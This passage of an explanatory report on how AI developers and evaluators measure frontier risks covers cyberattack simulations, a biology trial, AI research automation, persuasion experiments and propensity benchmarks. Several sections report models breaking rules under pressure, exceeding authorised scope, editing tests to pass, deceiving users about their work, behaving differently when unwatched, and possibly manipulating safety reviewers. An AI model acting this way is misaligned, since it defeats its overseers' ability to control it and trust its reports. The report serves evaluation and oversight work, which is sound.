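OpenAI later gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws, which it released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. According to the broadcaster CNA, OpenAI said that its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classified as high severity. OpenAI said they had also used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Apart from Mozilla's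 classification, these are OpenAI's own figures, but they concern real software that experts have examined for decades, so they are better evidence of whether the model meets the Critical definition than a score on planted flaws.

A model rated below Critical can still do significant damage. OpenAI says that Astra took no part in the July attack on Hugging Face, so models that OpenAI had not rated Critical broke into a real company.

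### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to test whether models can carry out a whole 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI compared models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which requires no special skill from an attacker, improved results by up to 59%. The best single run reached step 22.

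In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

A model must be very reliable to complete all 32 steps even 30% of the time. If each step were equally hard and independent of the others, it would need a success rate of about 96% per step. At 90% per step it would finish about 3% of the time, and at 99% about 72%. The completion rate can therefore rise very quickly once a model becomes fairly reliable. A model that never finishes may need only a small improvement to do so, which is why the average number of steps completed is worth reporting too.

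Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. This uncertainty hardly matters for some threat models. A gang with a 30% chance of breaking into each of five similar companies has an 83% chance of getting into at least one. But an attacker who needs to reach one particular target unnoticed would want much better odds.

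The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI's results show that a model can carry out a long sequence of steps without human help. They are weaker evidence that it could do so against a well-defended company, where it might have to avoid detection. A test with active defenders would be closer to OpenAI's Critical level.

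### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested the danger from biology with a randomized trial of 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together represent a method of producing a virus. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the sequence, against 6.6% in the group without.

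Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that the models nearly doubled the success rate. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the group with models. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

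The results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable to the models. The group that used them did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that people using a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

This result and the models' very high scores on biology questions can both be correct. The questions test whether a model knows what to do, while the trial tested whether a novice could do it, which also takes steady hands, clean technique and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. Suppose half of all novices can work out the right procedure on their own, 90% can with a model, and only a tenth of those who know the procedure can carry it out. The model would then raise overall success only from 5% to 9%.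 In groups the size of Hong and colleagues', that would mean about four successes without the model and seven with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The result is reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025. It gives no direct evidence about experts, who already have the manual skills and may need a model for something else. It also doesn't show how much later models help. A newer model might diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph, or people might have learned to ask better questions. The finding that a lack of practical skill limits novices is more likely to last, but it would matter less if a model could direct automated equipment, which OpenAI's Critical level for biology includes as a possibility.

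A developer also can't wait for a trial like this before deciding on safeguards. The participants did their work between June and August 2025, and the results came out six months later. OpenAI was already announcing stronger safeguards in June 2025 because its models were approaching the High level in biology. Acting early means some biologists will have harmless questions refused, but waiting would do much more harm if the models turned out to be dangerous.

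### Whether AI can automate AI research

Companies monitor the ability to automate AI research, though it harms nobody directly, because it could make all other dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, leaving less time to test for them and prepare safeguards. Anthropic has published several measures of this ability, and they give very different impressions of it.

Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code that Anthropic published in May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. In September Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

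Staff estimates are even higher. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Yet Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as roughly flat.

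These measures can all be accurate because they describe different things. Counting code treats a routine test as equal to a new training method and leaves out the work of deciding what to build. Test results on real research tasks leave out the help a model gives a researcher when it can't finish the job alone. Even a true 12-fold speedup on some tasks has a limited effect on a whole project. If half of a 100-day project goes 12 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes about 54 days, which is less than a twofold speedup.

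People may also spend the saved time on work that wasn't worth doing before. An engineer who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times faster at it, but the team may have needed only one chart. For this reason, METR (2026), in a survey published in May, asked about gains in value separately from gains in speed.

Controlled trials avoid some of these problems, but they become harder to run reliably as models become more useful. In February, METR (2026) reported that its latest estimate of how much AI speeds up software developers was probably too low. Developers who expected to gain most from AI were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it, and participants held back tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some of the same developers.

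### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold depends on whether AI-assisted research has doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not on the amount of code or time saved. The company's policy calls this "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Applying the threshold requires estimating how much faster progress has become and how much of the increase is due to AI.

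METR first examined Anthropic's reasoning about automated research when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially well before AI automated all of it.

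METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining internal data and interviewing staff, and published two reports on 5 November. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration that was happening.

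In the other report, METR estimated the acceleration itself, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence, METR put the speed-up at about twofold and said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and regards them as confirming what the companies had been saying. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same.

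METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level, slightly short of the doubling threshold. If the pace tripled, AI raised it to 2.6 times, well over the threshold. The uncertainty is too large to establish whether AI alone doubled the pace. According to Infobae, METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate progress on other work because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent growth look faster by comparison.

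The report's biggest weakness for outsiders is that Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but argued that the details would give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster. His reason is plausible, since METR was measuring the kind of knowledge that would speed up other developers, but the redactions still leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

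Critics also objected to the redactions, and some attributed Anthropic's progress to spending on computing power, which was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, describes both objections. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But steady growth in compute can still account for much of the progress, even if it doesn't explain why progress sped up.

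Naam is sceptical about a more extreme outcome, in which the loop of AI improving AI sustains itself. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger for this to happen, which is compatible with a doubling of the pace. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this finding because its view changed several times during the review.

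On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases this decision on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, Anthropic had published the system card, or technical report, for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The card states that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

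### Saturated tests and late results

A saturated test of dangerous capabilities can still work as an alarm, although critics object that these tests saturate just as general benchmarks do. If a model fails an easy hacking test, the developer has some evidence that it is safe. Once the model passes every test, the developer loses that evidence and has to assume that the danger may be real. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" decision about Astra followed the same reasoning. Saturation mainly causes problems afterwards, when the developer needs to know how strong its safeguards must be. Harder simulations and searches for flaws in real software can help for a while, but both take longer and are more expensive to check.

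Late results are a more serious problem. METR published its doubts about the mid-July models almost four months later. The estimates also rose as newer evidence came in. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR got 1.9 by including Anthropic's unreleased models. Anyone who waited for public models would have been behind the company's position throughout.

Developers can build in a safety margin by testing often and setting the alarm to go off before a model becomes dangerous. In the original version of its framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. But as research speeds up, the same amount of progress takes less time, so the margin gives developers less warning. If the pace of research doubles, a margin that used to last six months lasts three.

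The other remedy is to act on forecasts, as Anthropic did with its November decision. OpenAI's Critical level for AI research allows for this because one of its two indicators, a superhuman research agent, could show that a sustained fivefold speed-up is coming. The other indicator is the speed-up itself, which nobody can confirm until it has lasted several months. Acting on a forecast gains time, but forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than test scores, especially when the underlying data are secret.

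Anthropic prefers capability evaluations to a limit on pretraining loss. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November. The legislation has five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of AI development. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess the risks before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would run mandatory tests, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found the risks unacceptable.

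Testing a model before internal use would shorten the delay, which matters because public release is too late to find out that the model can escape its developer's controls. A risk assessment before training would still have to rely on earlier models, planned compute and expected loss.

Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts it would bind a company that wanted to get around it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that companies could game the risk reports, and says Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's law but really uses a separate policy. He also thinks neither testing nor auditing has "teeth" yet. The power to block a model would give them some force if regulators chose the tests and said beforehand which results would lead to a block. Without such thresholds, a company and its regulator could argue over each result while the company was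 already using the model internally.

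## Monitoring persuasion and other social abilities

Developers have been less consistent about monitoring persuasion than about monitoring weapons or cyberattack risks. OpenAI tracked persuasion from 2023, stopped in April 2025, and began covering a related risk in May 2026. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The companies differ partly over how severe the harm could be, but "persuasion" also covers several abilities that need different tests.

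### Persuasion, manipulation, sycophancy and reliance

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to move his savings into a risky fund. The chatbot could talk him out of it by showing him the fund's fees and past losses, which is rational persuasion, or talk him into it by falsely claiming that the fund closes to new investors tonight, which is manipulation. If he says he already likes the fund and the chatbot agrees just to please him, that is sycophancy. If after months of such conversations he feels unable to decide anything without the chatbot, or prefers it to his friends, he has become emotionally reliant on it.

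Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses a person's reasoning by misrepresenting facts or exploiting biases. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. By these definitions, the chatbot's false deadline is harmful even if the man ignores it. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques is narrower, since it applies only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

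Sycophancy is the reverse of persuasion, because the model shifts its answer towards the user's opinion. An evaluator can therefore test for sycophancy without human participants, but needs them to measure persuasion or reliance.

| Property | How evaluators can measure it | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Ask people's opinions before and after a conversation, and compare the change with a control group's | Whether the arguments were honest |
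| Manipulation | Count the replies that use tactics such as guilt, fear or false urgency | Whether the tactics work |
| Sycophancy | Ask the same question with different opinions attached, and count how often the answer follows the opinion | What the flattery does to users |
| Emotional reliance | Follow users for months, and compare them with people who have less access | Which of the model's habits caused it |

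Some benchmarks, such as DarkBench, test models for sycophancy and for tactics that keep users talking. But Akbulut and colleagues object that benchmarks reveal little about manipulation, because it succeeds only if a person changes their mind. Reliance is similarly hard to measure, since a benchmark can record that a model discourages users from leaving, but not that anyone has become dependent on it. Akbulut and colleagues don't fill this gap with their own experiments, because they leave companionship, romance and mental health to future work.

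Sycophancy can also distort a test of persuasion. Someone who starts at 60 on a 100-point scale might move to 90 just because the model agreed with them. People who change sides are therefore better evidence of persuasive skill, and Akbulut and colleagues count them separately from people whose existing opinion grows stronger.

### More manipulation without more effect

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. One group read cards with one-sided arguments. Another talked to a model instructed to promote one side without deceiving anyone, and a third talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics. The conversations were about public policy, investments or food supplements. Participants could then act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

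In the policy conversations, a second AI model checked each reply for eight tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not. Yet the two versions had similar effects on people's opinions about policy, with no statistically significant differences between them. Both did better than the cards on most measures.

Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a conversation was already going badly. Still, a developer who counts manipulative replies would learn how often a model behaves badly but little about how much it influences people.

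The results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's opinions less often than the cards did. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. So a reassuring result from British participants discussing politics would be weak evidence about Indian participants choosing a medicine.

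### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK. In each conversation, a model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed.

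Models instructed to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, the most of any strategy tested, compared with 8.3 points for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear, added only about 0.4 points.

The extra facts were often wrong. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the errors don't seem to have made the model more persuasive, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones. A developer might therefore be able to make a model more truthful without making it much less persuasive.

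Training compute was a poor guide to persuasiveness. Ten times as much compute raised persuasiveness by about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. It raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o trained with roughly 50 times the compute. Llama's training took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's compute threshold, so a compute filter would miss it.

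### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people who are good at persuasion. In four experiments, 6,923 participants exchanged typed messages with either an AI or a human persuader and were not told which. The table shows how many more points the AI moved opinion than each group of human persuaders did.

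| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1 (calculated slightly differently from the lead in the table), but the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

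The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. Normally it answered within a second, in 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limits on speed and length cut the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply, and may not carry over to spoken conversation or to readers who stop after two sentences. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting, which may have held back human persuaders who would normally use prepared text.

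In the last experiment, the AI competed with canvassers from a fundraising firm that had collected money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something unrelated, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. So the AI could change what people did as well as what they said they believed, although only a pound was at stake.

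Most of these effects had faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

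In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The later study found about 14% remaining after ten months, when almost nothing would have been left if the effect had kept fading at the first month's rate. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the change in opinion fades quickly and a small part lasts.

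### Persuasion in the companies' frameworks

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a risk. A model would reach the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the category and left it off its list of areas for further research. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company said it would stop assessing this risk before release. Instead, it would restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of use and watch for violations.

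OpenAI's first reason was that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, such as laws on showing where AI-generated content comes from. Its second was that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find only one criterion that would rule persuasion out, that the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. He replied that persuasion could become irreversible in practice, because the people who would have to undo it might no longer want to.

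Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and for people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies lowering the priority of risks just as their models came close to posing them. But an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, found the change reasonable. He said persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

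Experiments show that evaluators can measure how persuasive a model is before release, if they can recruit enough people. The results are harder to interpret, because a model can use the same skill to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory or into one. A high persuasion score is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a high score for making toxins.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for persuasion. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, September 2025) announced that it would cover models that could be misused to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm as a reasonable consequence. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), calls this threshold exploratory and doesn't put a number on "substantially", so evaluators could disagree about whether a shift of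 12.9 points that shrinks to 1.9 counts. Google recommends weaker security for a model at this threshold than for one that speeds up AI research, partly because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice, and the framework defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including through influence operations and election interference. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation.

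| Document | What it covers | What it requires the company to measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2023) | Persuasion, with four levels | How persuasive a model is, before release |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Not covered | Nothing on persuasion; OpenAI relies on usage rules and monitoring for misuse |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (2026) | Harmful manipulation, with one exploratory threshold | How close a model is to the threshold, before a new frontier model's first external release |
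| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Harmful manipulation, with no levels | No set measure; OpenAI prefers monitoring after release |

OpenAI's preference makes sense for influence operations. Usage logs might reveal that 500 accounts are sending voters the same message, which a test before release can't do. But the logs don't show whether the voters changed their minds, so OpenAI would still need experiments to measure an operation's effect. Neither company's framework sets a threshold for sycophancy or emotional reliance.

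### Whether persuasion signals severe risk

Persuasion could do severe harm by changing millions of minds slightly or a few important minds a lot. The experiments mostly concern the first. If a campaign got 200,000 voters in a close race to talk with a model and 2% of them switched to its side, the margin would change by 8,000 votes, which could decide the result. Skilled canvassers would struggle to hold that many conversations, but AI has made them cheap. Listeners' own judgment would offer little protection, because in the 2026 study the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied.

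Getting voters to talk to an AI is much harder than persuading them once they do. The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers, and the typical persuasive conversation about politics in the 2026 study lasted 14 minutes. If one voter in 50 agreed to such a conversation, the campaign would have to contact 10 million people to reach its 200,000. Its opponents could use the same technology, and most of the effect would fade unless the conversations took place shortly before the vote. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that audience size often matters more than how persuasive a message is. These limits are a good reason to treat AI campaigning as a gradual problem that election law and platform rules can address.

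The need to compete for attention is less of a safeguard against the companies that run popular chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to these chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, so a company that quietly tilted its model's answers would already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the best models. Monitoring by the company itself would be a weak safeguard, since the company would be doing the persuading.

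A model could instead persuade a few people in important positions, such as the staff who decide whether it is safe to release. Mowshowitz's objection is strongest here. A sufficiently persuasive model could convince people that it wasn't persuasive, and the monitoring OpenAI relies on after release would then come too late. Average effects on the public are a poor measure of this danger. An average shift of two points could mean that everyone moved two points, or that one person in 25 moved 50. The two might be roughly equivalent for an election, but a model that needs one employee to break a rule would benefit far more from a large effect on a few people.

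No experiment described here put a model in that position. Safety staff would know they were talking to an AI, could consult colleagues, and would have more than £1 at stake. But the model might have weeks to try to influence them and could learn what each of them cared about.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

Field trials would show whether the effects also occur outside paid experiments. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange messages with voters, so a campaign could choose at random which voters receive these messages and use official records to compare turnout between the two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in turnout from 50% to 51%, the trial would need about 39,000 people in each group. If a trial of that size found no effect, the case for treating mass persuasion as a severe risk would be much weaker.

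Researchers also need to know whether a model's persuasive effects add up over repeated conversations. If each conversation leaves a lasting shift of about two points, ten could move someone by 20 points, or by only about two if later conversations just renew the first effect. A study could test this by assigning people to one conversation or ten and surveying them a year later. The same design would help measure emotional reliance, which is hard to detect in a single conversation.

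Developers could supply the missing figures on exposure from their logs: how many people have long political conversations with a model, how often they come back, and whether the model argues for one side. With those figures, researchers could use the effect measured per conversation to estimate the effect on a whole population.

To test whether a model could manipulate safety staff, evaluators could give experienced reviewers a realistic approval task and have the model argue for the wrong decision over several days. They should report how many reviewers gave in as well as the average change of opinion. A model that won over only one reviewer in 100 would still have about an 18% chance of persuading at least one reviewer in an organisation where any of 20 could approve a release alone.

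## Monitoring what a model tends to do

A model that can talk a reviewer into approving its release, or break into well-defended networks, is dangerous only if it tries to or someone tells it to. Once several models have such an ability, a capability test no longer separates the safe ones from the unsafe. Suppose two equally skilled coding agents each do a million jobs a day. An agent that breaks its instructions in one job in 100 does so 10,000 times a day, while one that breaks them in one job in a million does so about once a day.

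OpenAI has already reached this stage with Astra, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity and then released. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's alignment as the main safeguard against harmful behaviour by the model itself, with monitoring as an additional layer.

Measuring propensities early may also be useful. A model can quickly gain a dangerous capability when someone fine-tunes it or gives it new tools, and it might hide one it already has. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) argues that evaluators should therefore find out what a model would do with a dangerous capability before the model has it.

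### The tendencies evaluators look for

The table gives the main tendencies that evaluators now measure, as they might appear in a coding agent.

| Tendency | Example | What evaluators can count |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Reports that it ran the tests when it skipped them | Reports that contradict the record of its actions |
| Exceeding its authorised scope | Changes a second database to get the first one working | Actions outside the permitted targets |
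| Gaming the score | Edits the test instead of repairing the program | Successes that didn't involve doing the task |
| Seeking access | Collects passwords that the job doesn't need | Permissions or resources it takes beyond those required |
| Gaming oversight | Behaves well only where it expects someone to check | Differences in behaviour between checked and unchecked work |

A model that games its score also makes its ability harder to measure. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 long tasks but cheats on 20 of the 50. Its success rate is 50% if evaluators count the cheating runs as successes, 30% if they count them as failures and 37.5% if they discard them. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, so it is less independent than METR's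 role might suggest.

### How PropensityBench measures a tendency

Sehwag and colleagues built PropensityBench to test whether models would misuse dangerous capabilities. Each scenario gives an agent a task and two tools that can complete it, one safe and one harmful. The tools are simulated, so the agent needs no real skill at hacking or chemistry, and its choice should reflect only its propensity.

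For example, an agent might need to read a server's logs and have two tools for doing so. One requests the logs through the approved channel, and the other forcibly escalates privileges. The instructions describe the damage the second tool would cause and forbid its use. The safe tool always fails, with an error message that attributes the failure to a fault elsewhere in the system, so the agent can only keep trying, give up or break the rule.

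The researchers then send up to 12 messages that increasingly pressure the agent. The first might come from an automated system and the last from a company's executives. The six kinds of pressure are deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent's own survival, offers of more power, and hints that nobody is checking. The agent gets up to 12 turns before the first message and after each later one. Its score is the share of scenarios in which it ever uses the forbidden tool.

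The benchmark has 979 scenarios covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation. Each is run once under each of the six kinds of pressure, which makes 5,874 tasks. The table shows results for seven of the 12 models tested. The last column shows results when the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings about it.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless name |
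|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe without pressure, but under pressure Gemini used the forbidden tool about six times as often. An evaluator who tested only without pressure would have missed this difference. The effect of the tool's name is also worrying. The agents had the same explicit warning whatever the tool was called, so much of the good behaviour in the middle column seems to depend on alarming words in the name.

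Asking a model about the rules would not have predicted any of this. When the researchers asked whether the forbidden tool was allowed, the models answered correctly more than 99% of the time.

The rise under pressure is hard to interpret because a longer run also gives the agent more chances to break the rule. GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 4.7% of scenarios before any pressure. An independent 4.7% chance at each of the 13 stages would produce at least one violation in 46.5% of scenarios, almost exactly its score under pressure. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives 39%, half its actual score, so pressure probably had a real effect on that model. More than 90% of GPT-4o's violations came immediately after a message, which suggests that the messages affected that model too. Runs of equal length with neutral reminders would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of run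 length.

Sehwag and colleagues also conclude that propensity is largely separate from general ability, because their correlation was only about 0.10. But with 12 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so more capable models could be considerably safer or considerably less safe.

These percentages don't measure how often models misbehave in real use. Suppose one real job in 10,000 blocks the permitted route and leaves a forbidden one open, and a model takes the forbidden route in 10% of those jobs. It would break the rule in one job in 100,000, or ten times a day if it did a million jobs a day. PropensityBench can help estimate how often a model takes the forbidden route in such situations, but only records of real work can show how often those situations arise.

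### Astra's results and the model OpenAI shelved

Companies also report propensity tests in their system cards. OpenAI built one for Astra after the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without OpenAI's production safeguards, compared with 0% for Astra. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

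These improvements are large, but a model can do better on a test because its developer trained it on similar cases. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify which evaluations it had built after training, and how its honeypot test (one with a planted temptation) related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. It added that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

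Good behaviour in one version of a model doesn't necessarily carry over to the next. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to external tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

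OpenAI released one model with a Critical rating for its capabilities, then held back the next, GPT-6.1, because of its tendencies. None of these reports gives a failure rate, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short or what failure rate OpenAI would have accepted.

The tests also revealed a trade-off between finishing tasks and staying within scope. GPT-6.1 had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it overcome obstacles. An agent that lacks a password might need to stop and ask, or might only need to check the project's documentation. Evaluators should therefore report completed tasks alongside violations, since an agent that gave up at every obstacle would never exceed its scope. OpenAI plans to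 investigate the cause of the regression. It also plans to give the underlying model more reinforcement learning for future versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

### What a clean record can rule out

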